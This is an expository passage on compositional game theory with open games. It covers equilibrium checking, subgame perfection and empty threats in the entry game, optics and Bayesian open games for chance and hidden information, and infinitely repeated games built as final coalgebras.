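Every context must be checked, even though most will never arise, because a modeller can build a surrounding game for any context (x, k). One piece outputs x and the other computes the payoff using k, and neither contains any players. If two components have different best responses in even one context, attaching these two pieces gives a complete game in which the difference appears. The modeller can skip some contexts only if they know something about what will be attached. For instance, it is safe to replace the maximiser with the habitual driver if site A will pay more than site B whatever else happens in town.

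*The game semantics of game theory* (2019) describes a contest between the System, which is the open game, and the Environment, which chooses the context. The System wins if its strategies are in equilibrium in that context, and otherwise the Environment wins. The habitual driver's policy of parking at A wins against every Environment, because this driver is content with A in any context. The maximiser has no policy that always wins, and parking at A loses if the Environment gives B the higher payoff.

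Ghani also measures how far apart two components are when they are similar but not identical. Let s and s′ be two selection functions on the same options. They are within ε of each other if, for every payoff function k, each option that s accepts under k is one that s′ accepts under some payoff function differing from k by at most ε at every option, and the same holds with s and s′ exchanged. The distance between s and s′ is the greatest lower bound of all such ε.

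By this measure, a driver who accepts any site within 0.1 of the best is at most 0.1 away from a maximiser. The habitual driver is infinitely far from a maximiser, because a maximiser accepts B whenever B has the higher payoff, and no change to the payoffs, however large, will make the habitual driver accept it.

Ghani proves that if two components are in parallel and each is within ε of its replacement, the pair is within ε of the replacement pair. The proof assumes that one can always tell whether two moves are the same, which is true for any finite set of moves. The result is weaker for sequential games, where a replacement can increase the distance between the overall games. Ghani states without proof that this increase is bounded.

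### The cost of covering every context

A sceptic could object that this only moves the difficulty into describing the components, because each component's description contains an answer for every context, and there may be an enormous number of contexts.

The number of possible continuations grows quickly. The pair of decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, before the modeller adds the payoff table, has four joint outcomes. If each player's payoff must be 0, 1, 2 or 3, there are 16 possible pairs of payoffs for each outcome, so there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible continuations. Each continuation is a complete payoff table for two players, and the prisoner's dilemma is one of them. To store an answer for every context, the modeller would have to solve all 65,536 games but would use only one of the solutions. With three players, there are eight outcomes and 64 possible lists of payoffs for each, which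 makes 64⁸ continuations, or about 281 trillion. If payoffs can be any real number, there are infinitely many continuations.

The best response function can be a short rule, so nobody needs to store such a table. A maximiser with two options only has to compare two numbers. A single player in this example has 16 continuations, but they fall into three cases: the first option has the higher payoff, the second does, or they tie. The pair of players requires four comparisons, two for each player, so its 65,536 continuations fall into 3⁴ = 81 cases.

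The joining rules also compute contexts only as needed. To test whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, we need only k₁ and k₂ for that profile, each with two entries. The other 65,535 payoff tables are not needed.

This answers the objection as far as storage is concerned, but an analyst can still reuse the description of a game more reliably than its solution. Suppose an economist has found the equilibrium between two car makers at one tyre price. When a tyre maker joins the model and can choose the price, that result covers only one of the possible prices. The economist can reuse the description of the car makers, but must solve their game again at the other prices unless a formula covers all of them.

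### Checking an equilibrium and finding one

Computing an equilibrium can mean either checking whether a proposed strategy profile is an equilibrium or finding an equilibrium given only the game.

The joining rules are well suited to checking whether a proposed strategy profile is an equilibrium. Once the profile is fixed, every component has a definite context, so the analyst can test each component separately. If twenty players move simultaneously and have two moves each, the analyst needs the payoffs at the proposed profile and at the twenty profiles in which one player switches, which is 21 profiles out of more than a million. A failed check also shows which component contains a player who would prefer a different move. Checking takes more work when a player can choose any price from a continuous range, because the player has infinitely many alternatives and the analyst needs calculus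 or a sample of prices.

Checking one strategy profile doesn't show whether any other profile is an equilibrium, so a failed check doesn't show whether the game has one. The analyst generally can't find an equilibrium by solving the first component and then the second, because the first component's context depends on the second player's strategy. When the players move simultaneously, the second component's context also depends on the first player's strategy. The joining rules give the conditions that the two strategies must satisfy together, but no method for finding such strategies other than trying every profile.

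The Open Game Engine, the main software for open games, reflects this difference. According to CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), the engine is "fundamentally designed as an equilibrium checker", and its developers had to adapt it before simulated players could learn their strategies.

### Does composition make equilibria easier to find?

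There is strong evidence that finding equilibria is hard in general. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. But Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, along with Chen and Deng, showed in 2006 that finding one can take prohibitively long, as *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) recounts. Chen and Deng's result applies even to two-player games.

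Ghani and colleagues remark in the 2018 paper that these hardness results concern monolithic games, and they leave algorithms that exploit composition to future work. It is reasonable to hope for fast algorithms of this kind for games with a helpful structure, but none can work for all open games unless the hardness results can be overcome in general. Any finite game with two simultaneous players consists of two maximisers in parallel, followed by a payoff function, so a fast method for every composite would also solve every game of this kind. The components in these games are trivial, since each player just picks the option with the highest expected payoff, and all of the difficulty comes from joining them.

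Composition does help when the interactions happen one at a time. In *Game Petri Nets*, Zhu (2026) studies systems in which the outcome of one small game determines which game comes next. He represents them with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places, and attaches a small game to some of the places. One example is a maintenance job that passes through negotiation, inspection and authorisation.

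Zhu proves that if only one game is active at a time, a set of strategies is an equilibrium of the whole system exactly when it is an equilibrium of each small game with adjusted payoffs. The adjustment adds the expected value of whatever comes next to each player's immediate payoff. If the system has no loops, an analyst can start with the last games and work backwards, solving each game once. To solve an earlier game, the analyst needs only the values of the later games at their entry points. This works even when the players' interests are not directly opposed.

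Decomposing a game can greatly reduce the computation needed to solve it. Zhu cites an earlier study of an enterprise network with 39 segments, in which a decomposed model of about 10⁴ tree nodes replaced a single game tree of roughly 10²⁵. Where Zhu proves a bound on the computation, the total is a sum over the small games instead of a product. The bound doesn't include the computation needed to construct the full net, which can also be large.

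When a later game has several equilibria, an analyst working backwards must still choose one, and the choice can change the solution of the earlier decision. Suppose the first food truck's owner must buy a licence for 2.5 before playing the parking game, and earns nothing by staying out. The licence is worth buying if the game will end at (A, B), where the truck earns 3, but not if it will end at (B, A), where the truck earns 2.

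Zhu also gives conditions under which the method that failed for the food trucks works. If a player's moves don't affect the chances of reaching any later game, later games add the same amount to the payoff of each of that player's options, so they can't change the choice. When this holds for every player in every game, the equilibria of the separate games together form an equilibrium of the whole. A similar result holds for parallel systems that share no resources and whose payoffs add up, such as food trucks in two different towns.

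Loops, such as a failed repair going back to an earlier stage, make the problem harder because the value of each game in the loop depends on the values of the others. If two players have exactly opposed interests and discount future payoffs, repeatedly updating the values is guaranteed to converge on the right ones. For other payoffs, Zhu can still separate the loops from the rest of the system and solve them one at a time, but the calculation within a loop is not guaranteed to converge.

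## Why can a game built in sequence keep equilibria that rest on empty threats?

Backward induction solves every later stage of a game, including stages that the players never reach, but the rule for joining open games in sequence tests the second game only at the state that the first game's strategy produces. Plans for other states go untested, so the composite's equilibria need not be subgame perfect.

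### The entry game

The market entry game is the standard illustration. A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the firm already there, the incumbent, either fights it with low prices or accommodates it. The table lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

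As an open game, this is two decisions in sequence. One copy of the entrant's move goes to the incumbent and another goes to the payoff function. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent has nothing to decide, but the modeller can give it a choice anyway, one that doesn't affect the payoffs.

Suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight if the entrant enters. The sequential rule imposes two conditions on this profile:

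- Given the incumbent's plan, the entrant's continuation is k₁(out) = 0 and k₁(in) = −1, so staying out must be the best move. It is.
- The incumbent's state is "out", so its plan must do as well as any other after the entrant stays out. It does, because the incumbent gets 2 whatever it planned.

The profile is therefore an equilibrium of the composite. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating, so it would have no reason to carry out its threat. The incumbent's best response function covers every context, including those with the state "in", so it contains this information, but the sequential rule doesn't use it.

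In the only other equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates, and this one is subgame perfect. The threat to fight would be credible if the incumbent could commit to it before the entrant chose, but that would be a different game, in which the incumbent moves first. In that game, committing to fight would keep the entrant out and earn the incumbent 2, instead of the 1 it would earn by committing to accommodate.

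The food trucks give another example if the second driver arrives after the first has parked. Suppose the second driver plans to park at site A wherever the first one parks. As before, the first driver then does better at B, and the second earns 3 at A. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, but if the first driver took A, the second would earn more by going to B. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the first driver takes A and the second always takes the free site.

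Some equilibria fail subgame perfection without involving a threat. If the second driver plans to park at B whatever happens, the first driver takes A. The second driver's plan would be a mistake if the first driver took B, but that mistake doesn't affect where anyone parks.

In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges traces the problem to both composition rules, in which the players in each component reason as though they know the strategies in the other. An open game has its solution concept built in, whereas game theorists normally write down a game first and then choose one, such as Nash equilibrium or subgame perfect equilibrium.

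### Does the order of moves matter at all?

In *subgame perfect equilibrium for open games*, a public discussion thread among category theorists, Robin Piedeleu (2021) asked Hedges what sequential composition is for if it doesn't lead to subgame perfection. He argued that the equilibria are the same as if the players had moved simultaneously. The type of the second player's decision includes an observation of the first move, but he thought this made no difference to the result.

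Hedges replied that observing the first move lets the second player's strategy be a function of it, which is impossible when the moves are simultaneous. Piedeleu was not convinced, because he thought the first player still acts as if nobody will observe the move. He ended by suggesting that he and Hedges probably agreed but were expressing it differently.

The entry game supports Piedeleu's claim, because the equilibria are again "stay out, fight" and "enter, accommodate" if the two firms choose simultaneously with the payoffs in the table. Matching pennies does not support it. In that game, the first player gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. There is no non-random equilibrium when the players choose simultaneously. When the second player sees the first coin before choosing, the second player has four strategies.

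| Second player's strategy | k₁(heads) | k₁(tails) | First player's best move | Is the second player's reply to it best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | Heads | No |
| Always tails | 0 | 1 | Tails | No |
| Copy the first coin | 1 | 1 | Either | No |
| Show the opposite | 0 | 0 | Either | Yes |

The sequential game has two equilibria, both subgame perfect. The second player shows the opposite face to the first player's in both, and the first player shows heads in one and tails in the other.

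In the simultaneous game, the first player's continuation holds the second player's move fixed, but in the sequential game it includes the second player's reaction σ₂(x) to each first move x. The objection therefore fails, because the first player in the sequential game takes into account that the second player will observe the move.

Piedeleu is right about the second player, whose reply in both versions must be best against the move that the first player actually makes. Any equilibrium (x, y) of the simultaneous game survives in the sequential one, because the second player can adopt the strategy "always y", which leaves the first player with the same continuation as before. Under the ordinary rule, letting the second player see the first move can add equilibrium outcomes but never remove any. Removing the ones that rest on empty threats requires a stronger condition.

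Hedges told Piedeleu that it was "kind of embarrassing how difficult this turns out to be", but that the problem was "more or less solved". The sequential rule leaves out the later players' best responses at states that the earlier players don't produce, and the solutions all use this information.

### Working backwards with selection functions

The oldest solution predates open games. Escardó and Oliva defined a product of selection functions that carries out backward induction, the method of solving the last move first. Let ε be the first player's selection function and δ the second player's, and suppose that each returns a single option. If q gives the outcome of every pair of moves, the product takes three steps:

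1. For every possible first move x, let b(x) be the move that δ selects when it values each y by q(x, y).
2. Let a be the move that ε selects when it values each x by q(x, b(x)).
3. Return the pair (a, b(a)).

In the entry game, the first step gives b(in) = accommodate. The incumbent is indifferent after "out", so δ can return either option there. The entrant then compares 0 for staying out with 1 for entering, and the product returns "enter, accommodate". The product excludes the threat to fight because it computes the incumbent's reply to entry before the entrant's choice. For a longer game, the modeller applies the product repeatedly.

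Escardó and Oliva proved that this method computes a subgame perfect play. *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory* (Bolt, 2021) generalises the result to other kinds of selection function. But if a player's selection function can return several acceptable options, the product no longer gives exactly the set of subgame perfect plays.

A small change to the entry game shows why. Suppose the incumbent gets 1 after entry whether it fights or accommodates, while the entrant's payoffs stay the same. There are now two subgame perfect plays. Either the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight, or it enters and the incumbent accommodates. A product that collects every acceptable reply keeps both "fight" and "accommodate" after entry. If it allows the entrant to enter, its results include "enter, fight", which no subgame perfect equilibrium produces. If it doesn't,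 its results leave out "enter, accommodate". Both errors arise because the product doesn't record which reply made entry worthwhile. Bolt shows that the product instead computes the plays allowed by a different solution concept, related to repeatedly deleting strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

This approach replaces sequential composition of open games instead of repairing it. A selection function has no coplay function and no wires to connect it to other games. The basic product also assumes that each player sees all the earlier moves, so it can't by itself represent two car makers who respond to a tyre price simultaneously. Modelling them requires a different operation, the Nash product, which returns mutual best replies.

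### Changing the composition rule

Another idea is to keep open games but strengthen the sequential rule, so that it tests the second game after every strategy the first game could have used. This would rule out the threat to fight in the entry game, but the stronger rule is incompatible with parallel composition.

Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, want to meet. Each chooses the station or the park without seeing the other's choice, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. We draw their decisions in separate rows of a string diagram, with Ben's a little to the left of Ann's. If we read the rows as parallel, then in equilibrium each friend's choice must be a best response to the other's actual choice, so either both go to the station or both go to the park.

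We can also read the diagram from left to right, as one column followed by another, with Ben's decision in the first game and Ann's in the second. The stronger rule then requires Ann's choice to be best after every choice Ben could make, because it treats Ben's move as the start of a subgame, although Ann hasn't seen it. Neither place is best for her in every case, so the game has no equilibrium. The same diagram therefore has two meanings, which the axioms of a monoidal category forbid.

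Hedges lists subgame perfect equilibria of perfect information games among the results of his thesis, where he used a modified composition written ∘SP. In *Morphisms of open games*, he calls this a failed attempt, because ∘SP doesn't form a symmetric monoidal category with parallel composition and so doesn't support string diagrams.

*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* nevertheless gives the stronger rule in its summary of the basic theory and claims that open games form a symmetric monoidal category under that rule, but Ann and Ben's game is a counterexample. The definition Ghani and colleagues published in 2018 has only the weaker condition, which Bolt and colleagues keep in their more general theory.

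### States that split into parts

In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges leaves both composition rules alone and changes what counts as a solution. He defines a state of an open game G from (X, S) to (Y, R) as a pair (σ, k) such that

(σ, σ) belongs to B(h, k) for every h in X.

Here σ must be an equilibrium for the continuation k whatever happened earlier. This "state" differs from the state in a context, which Hedges calls the history and writes h.

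The incumbent's possible histories are "out" and "in". A plan to fight is acceptable after "out" but not after "in", so it can't be part of a state, while a plan to accommodate can. The whole entry game has no incoming wires and only one possible history, the trivial one. Requiring acceptability "for every h" therefore adds nothing, and both Nash equilibria are states of the whole game.

If τ is a state of the second game for the continuation k, and σ is a state of the first game for the continuation that τ and k produce, then (σ, τ) is a state of the composite. Hedges calls this result backward induction, and he calls a state of the composite separable if it comes from states of the parts in this way. A composite can also have states that are not separable.

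In the entry game, the incumbent's part must be a plan to accommodate. The entrant's continuation then gives 0 for staying out and 1 for entering, so the entrant's part must be to enter. So "enter, accommodate" is separable, while "stay out, fight" is a state of the whole game that can't be split.

Hedges proves that this holds for all finite sequential games in which every player sees all earlier moves and those moves don't affect which moves are available later. The states of such a game correspond to its pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and the separable states correspond to its subgame perfect equilibria. One can therefore draw a game once and choose either solution concept afterwards, as in classical game theory.

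His worked example is a larger entry game. The payoffs are again 0 and 2 if the entrant stays out, but after entry both firms choose simultaneously whether to fight or accommodate.

| After entry | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant fights | −3, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Entrant accommodates | −2, −1 | 3, 1 |

After entry, the only equilibrium is for the entrant and the incumbent both to accommodate. The complete game has three Nash equilibria. In the only separable one, the entrant enters and both accommodate. In the other two, the entrant stays out because the incumbent threatens to fight. These two differ only in what the entrant would have done after entering.

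The available moves depend on whether the entrant enters, so Hedges adds an operation called external choice. It combines two games into one and uses the earlier move to determine which is played. After "out", this is a game with no players that returns 0 to the entrant. After "in", it is the post-entry game. The model omits the incumbent's payoff of 2 after "out" because the incumbent has no choice to make there. A state of the combined game consists of a state of each part, so the incumbent's plan must be good even if the entrant never enters.

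This approach requires much heavier mathematics. Hedges has to define maps between open games, called morphisms, which translate one game's strategies and outer wires into another's and preserve best responses. A state is then a map from the empty game, and separability is a statement about joining such maps along their edges. The games and maps form the double category mentioned earlier, which has two directions of composition instead of one.

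Splitting also doesn't help when players move simultaneously. Hedges shows that a state of several parallel decisions can be split only if no player's payoff depends on what the others do, which means there is no strategic interaction. In the larger entry game, an analyst must still use ordinary methods to find the equilibrium after entry.

### Conditioning the later game

Ghani, Clemens Kupke, Alasdair Lambert and Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg take a more direct route in *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*. They modify the second game before joining it to the first. Given a game H with strategy profiles Σ and a set A of possible earlier moves, they define a conditioned game A → H as follows:

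- A strategy profile is a function f that assigns a profile of H to every a in A.
- The game observes a, plays H with the profile f(a), and outputs a together with the resulting move.
- The function f is an equilibrium if, for every a′ in A, f(a′) is an equilibrium of H with the continuation k(a′, −).

In the last condition, k(a′, −) maps each later move to its result when the earlier move is a′. The condition applies to every a′, whichever move the first game produced.

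In the entry game, let H be the incumbent's decision to fight or accommodate, made without observing anything. Conditioning H on the set {out, in} gives the incumbent a separate choice after each of the entrant's moves. The choice f(in) must be the best response to entry, which is to accommodate. The modeller then joins the conditioned game to the entrant's decision with the ordinary sequential rule. The entrant enters because its continuation payoff is 1 from entering and 0 from staying out.

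When three players move in sequence, the modeller first conditions the third player's game on the second player's moves and joins it to the second player's game. The modeller then conditions the result on the first player's moves and joins it to the first player's game. Each later player must then have a good reply to every sequence of earlier moves. Repeating this step forever gives an infinitely repeated game.

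This keeps the ordinary composition rule and needs less machinery than Hedges's morphisms, but the solution concept becomes part of the model again, so comparing the Nash and subgame perfect equilibria of one game requires building it twice. The modeller also has to decide where conditioning is appropriate. If Ann's decision were conditioned on Ben's, she would have a separate choice for each place Ben might go, although she can't see where he went.

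The paper's main results cover only games that have no incoming state and pass utility back unchanged. For these games, the discrepancy over the composition rule doesn't matter, because a conditioned game already covers every earlier move. The paper leaves a more explicit account of the link with subgame perfect equilibrium to future work.

Both repairs that keep the ordinary rule require more checking. If twenty players move in turn, each choosing between two moves, a proposed profile reaches only twenty decision points. Subgame perfection requires a good choice after every possible sequence of earlier moves, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 decision points to check. If each player's strategy follows a short rule, it may be possible to check many of them at once.

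### Later versions

Conditioning also works in games with chance. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* uses it for a different market entry game, in which two firms decide in turn whether to enter a market. It conditions the second firm's game on the first firm's decision and then joins the two in sequence. In the expected subgame perfect equilibrium, the first firm enters and the second does the opposite of whatever the first does, so it stays out.

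Other later work keeps Nash equilibrium. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021) give a general method for turning game trees into open games, including trees where the available moves depend on earlier ones and trees where some moves are hidden. They prove that the translated game has the same Nash equilibria as the original tree, but prove no corresponding result for subgame perfect equilibria.

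Their construction first builds the rules of the game and then gives each player a selection function over complete strategies. In the entry game, the incumbent's selection function compares "fight if entered" with "accommodate if entered" by their payoffs. If the entrant stays out, both strategies give the incumbent 2, so argmax includes both and the equilibrium that rests on the empty threat remains.

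## What changes with chance, hidden information, repetition and approximate play?

The open games described so far do not involve chance. Their players never randomise, know every payoff, play a fixed number of rounds and choose exact best responses. Bolt and colleagues consider the first two restrictions severe because most situations that interest economists violate them. For example, a used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer does, and bidders at an auction may not know how many rivals they have.

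### Why lenses fail when moves are random

Let D(Y) be the set of probability distributions on Y that give positive probability to only finitely many elements. A random function from X to Y assigns a distribution in D(Y) to each x. The rule for joining lenses fails if we add chance in the natural way, by letting both functions in a lens be random and leaving the definition otherwise unchanged.

The backward function of two joined lenses, u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), q)), applies v₁ to x a second time to recover the value that passed between them. A deterministic function gives the same value both times, but if v₁ is random, the second application is a new draw and may give a different value.

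Suppose we join three lenses:

- The first tosses a coin and sends the face forward. On the way back, it passes on whatever it receives.
- The second sends the face on unchanged. On the way back, it returns 1 if the response matches the face that came in, and 0 otherwise.
- The third is a counit, which sends the face straight back.

There is only one coin, so the result should always be 1. Joining the second and third lenses first gives this answer, because together they return 1 for either face. If we join the first and second lenses first, the composite tosses the coin twice, once to give the counit a face and once to make the comparison, and the two tosses agree only half the time. Composition is no longer associative, so the same string diagram has two meanings.

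The proof of associativity relies on a property of ordinary functions. Copying x and applying f to each copy gives the same result as applying f once and copying the answer. Bolt and colleagues point out that a random function has this property only if each input always gives the same output.

### Optics

The repair is to store the result of the first toss. An optic from (X, S) to (Y, R) has three parts:

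- a set A of possible memories, known as the residual
- a forward function v: X → D(A × Y)
- a backward function u: A × R → D(S)

The forward function produces an output y and a memory a together, so the two can be correlated. The backward function takes the memory and the response r but no longer has access to x, so anything it needs from the forward pass must be in the memory.

Bolt and colleagues write the set of all optics from (X, S) to (Y, R) as

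∫ᴬ (X → D(A × Y)) × (A × R → D(S))

The integral sign here stands for a coend, a construction from category theory, not an integral from calculus. In this formula, an optic consists of some set A of possible memories, a forward function that writes to A and a backward function that reads from it. The coend also specifies when two such choices count as the same optic. If a function f converts one kind of memory into another, applying f at the end of the forward pass gives the same optic as applying it at the start of the backward pass. For example, an optic that records a coin as "heads" or "tails" is the same as one that records it as 1 or 0 and translates later, and an outside observer could never tell the two apart.

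We join two optics by keeping both memories as a pair. In the coin example, the second optic stores the face that passed through it and uses this record for the comparison. The coin is not tossed again, and both groupings return 1.

Mitchell Riley had already worked out the general theory of optics, and Bolt and colleagues credit him with suggesting it for open games. When nothing is random, optics are equivalent to lenses, because a copy of x can always serve as the memory.

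### Contexts that preserve correlations

Optics fix the play and coplay functions, but the best response function also needs a new kind of context. If the state becomes a distribution on X and the continuation becomes a random function from Y to R, the context loses any connection between what a player sees and what the others see.

For example, suppose the two food truck drivers both see the same fair coin flip. If it lands heads, the first driver parks at A and the second at B, and if it lands tails, they swap. After heads, the first driver earns 3 at A and would earn 1 at B. After tails, the first driver earns 2 at B and would earn 1.5 at A. The second driver faces the same choices with heads and tails swapped. Neither can gain by ignoring the coin, and each earns 2.5 on average.

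This arrangement fails the test with the obvious kind of context, because the first driver's continuation has to average over the second driver's behaviour without conditioning on the coin flip that the first driver saw. The second truck then seems equally likely to be at either site, so k(A) = ½ × 3 + ½ × 1.5 = 2.25 and k(B) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. The first driver would choose A whichever way the coin landed.

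With three games in parallel, the result also depends on how we group them. Suppose an onlooker bets that the trucks will park at different sites. If we group the two drivers, the onlooker's continuation uses the shared coin, so the onlooker always wins. If we group the onlooker with one driver, the continuation uses a separate coin for each driver, so the onlooker wins half the time. Bolt and colleagues found this problem when they tried to prove that the simpler games form a monoidal category.

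Their solution is a context with three parts:

- a set Θ of states that the player can't observe
- a joint distribution p on Θ × X, called the prior
- a continuation k: Θ × Y → D(R), which depends on the hidden state as well as the player's move

For the first driver, Θ can record which face the second driver saw. Under the prior, both drivers see heads with probability ½ and both see tails with probability ½. After seeing heads, the first driver can infer that the second truck will be at B.

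Such a context is itself an optic, from (1, R) to (X, Y), with Θ as its memory. It sends an observation to the player, takes the player's move as the response and returns a payoff. When games are joined, each game's context still comes from running the other games with their current strategies, but Θ now keeps whatever the old rules would have discarded. Bolt and colleagues prove that the resulting games form a symmetric monoidal category.

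### Players who update their beliefs

The basic decision also changes. A strategy is now a function σ: X → D(Y), which assigns a random choice of move to each observation. After observing x, the player replaces the prior with a posterior, which gives the probability of each hidden state in the light of x:

p(θ | x) = p(θ, x) / Σ p(θ′, x), where the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ

The strategy is a best response if, for every x that occurs with positive probability, σ(x) maximises the expected value of k under this posterior.

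Bolt and colleagues work through an example with two coins that favour the same side. Each coin lands on that side 75% of the time, and the favoured side is equally likely to be heads or tails. A player tosses one coin and sees the result, while someone else secretly tosses the other. The player gets 1 for guessing the hidden result correctly and 0 otherwise. The probability that both coins land heads is ½ × 0.75² + ½ × 0.25² = 5/16, and the probability that the player sees heads and the hidden coin lands tails is 3/16. After the player sees heads, the posterior probability of a hidden head is therefore (5/16) / (5/16 + 3/16) = 5/8. The best response is to guess the face the player saw.

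Maximisation and Bayes' rule appear only in this definition of a decision. The joining rules don't depend on either, so a modeller could use, for example, a player who reacts too weakly to evidence. The only requirement is that the player's choice doesn't depend on how the modeller labels the hidden states, because contexts that differ only in those labels are equal. Bolt and colleagues prove that Bayesian updating meets this requirement.

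### Games with hidden information

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard treatment of hidden information in 1967 and 1968. Each player has a type, which contains what they privately know, and everyone starts with the same prior over all the players' types. Each player learns their own type, updates their beliefs about the others and chooses an action. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player of any type can raise their expected payoff by changing their own action.

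A player could instead evaluate a whole strategy before learning their type. Its expected payoff is then the average of its expected payoffs for each type, weighted by the types' probabilities. A strategy maximises this average exactly when it does as well as possible for every type with positive probability, so both tests give the same equilibria if no type has zero probability.

To build such a game, the modeller draws the types from the prior, sends each player their own type, places the players in parallel and connects the types and actions to a payoff function. Bolt and colleagues prove that the resulting open game has the same best responses as Harsanyi's game. Their first example is an auction in which two bidders submit sealed bids and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. Each bidder's type is the value they place on the item. To model the sale of a different item, the modeller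 changes only the prior. A bidder who values a building contract highly has reason to think that the rival does too, whereas a bidder's value for a painting by an obscure artist may reveal little about the rival's.

Open games can also model George Akerlof's market for lemons. A seller knows the quality of a used car and names a price, and a buyer sees the price but not the quality. In the diagram, one wire carries the quality to the seller and another carries it to the payoff function, but none carries it to the buyer.

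Suppose a good car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to the buyer, a bad car is worth 2 to its owner and 4 to the buyer, and the two kinds are equally common. If every owner asks for 8, the buyer refuses, because a car is worth only 7 to the buyer on average. If only owners of good cars asked for 8 and the buyer always accepted, owners of bad cars would ask for 8 as well. The buyer therefore can't tell from an asking price of 8 that the car is good, even though selling a good car at 9 would benefit both sides.

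Bayesian open games include ordinary Nash equilibrium with randomisation as a special case. They also include correlated equilibrium, in which players respond to signals from a shared random source, as the drivers do with their coin. However, the best response condition does not constrain how players respond to observations with probability zero. If no seller ever asks for 9, the formula for the buyer's posterior after seeing that price divides by zero, and any reply to it satisfies the condition. Game theorists have stronger concepts, such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium, which specify the players' beliefs explicitly. Bolt and colleagues say it is an open question whether compositional game theory can include them.

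Bolt and colleagues also prove that Bayesian open games reproduce the best responses of game trees in which all paths have the same length and all positions at a given stage belong to the same player and offer the same moves. Other trees can be padded with dummy moves to fit this form. They call this padding unsatisfactory and present the result as evidence of what Bayesian open games can express, not as a practical way to translate game trees.

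### Another approach to mixed strategies

If players may randomise, matching pennies has an equilibrium. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. The first player, who wins if the coins match, gets an expected payoff of q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so randomising is a best response only if q = ½. By the same reasoning, randomising is a best response for the second player only if the first shows heads with probability ½. So the only fixed point is for both players to show heads with probability ½.

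*Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* obtains such equilibria differently, by having each player randomise once over complete strategies instead of separately after each observation. For example, if the second player can see the first coin, they might toss a coin at the start to choose between the plans "always heads" and "always tails". In Bayesian open games, they would see the first coin and then randomise. Bolt and colleagues note that the two kinds of randomisation lead to the same equilibria under mild assumptions.

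The composition rule in the earlier paper uses a distributive law, a rule for swapping the order of two constructions. Here it turns a probability distribution over sets into a set of probability distributions. Maaike Zwart and Dan Marsden showed that no such law can satisfy all the usual conditions. A weaker version exists, and it is strong enough to prove that sequential composition is associative.

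This approach models players who randomise, but it doesn't give them private information or beliefs to update. It is also unclear what its construction does in general when the second game can't respond to the moves of the first. For a modeller who only needs mixed strategies, the approach has an advantage because it keeps ordinary strategies as the starting point. Bayesian open games cover much more, but they replace both lenses and contexts.

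Atkey and colleagues' staged proof method covers both variants. For games with mixed strategies, they reorder the stages, adding the strategies before the equilibrium condition.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, but other equilibria can appear if the players repeat it forever. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a payoff n rounds from now counts for βⁿ times its value. One can also read β as the probability of another round.

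Suppose both players use permanent retaliation. Each cooperates until somebody defects, then defects in every later round. If both keep cooperating, each gets

2 + 2β + 2β² + … = 2/(1 − β)

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round. The other player then defects forever, so the best the first player can do is to defect as well and get 1 in every later round:

3 + β + β² + … = 3 + β/(1 − β)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − β) ≥ 3 + β/(1 − β). Multiplying both sides by 1 − β gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2β, so the condition is β ≥ ½. At β = ½, both options are worth 4. At β = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting is worth 12. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison later.

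The threat is also credible. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, so cooperating in any round would lower a player's payoff in that round from 1 to 0 without changing later play.

*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* gives cooperation of this kind as an example of an equilibrium that doesn't come from repeating the equilibrium of a single round. This doesn't prevent the repeated game from being compositional, because the context of each round includes the future. To find the context of the first round, we add the discounted value of what follows to each entry in the payoff table. If both players cooperate, the future is worth 2β/(1 − β) to each. After any other outcome, it is worth β/(1 − β). When β = 0.9, these values are 18 and 9, and the table becomes:

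| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| First defects | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this table. The players are the same two maximisers as before. Their best response function already covered every table, so explaining why they cooperate requires no change to their description.

### Building an infinite game from one round

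Sequential composition can join any finite number of rounds, but an infinite game has no last round. Ghani, Kupke, Lambert and Nordvall Forsberg solve this problem with a final coalgebra, which computer scientists use to describe programs that run forever.

A coalgebra is a set with a rule that unfolds each element by one step. For infinite sequences, the rule splits a sequence into its first entry and the rest. The states of a traffic light unfold in the same way, since each gives a colour to show now and a next state. Unfolding repeatedly from any state gives exactly one infinite sequence of colours. The set of infinite sequences is called final because every process of this kind maps into it in exactly one way.

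For a game G with moves Y, one step of unfolding consists of a round of G followed by another game that can react to the moves in that round. The infinite game G∞ unfolds into a round of G followed by another copy of itself:

G∞ ≅ (Y → G∞) ∘ G

The arrow is the conditioning operation that gives later players a separate strategy for every earlier move. Ghani and co-authors prove that G∞ is the final game with this structure. To state the theorem, they had to define maps between open games that preserve play and equilibria.

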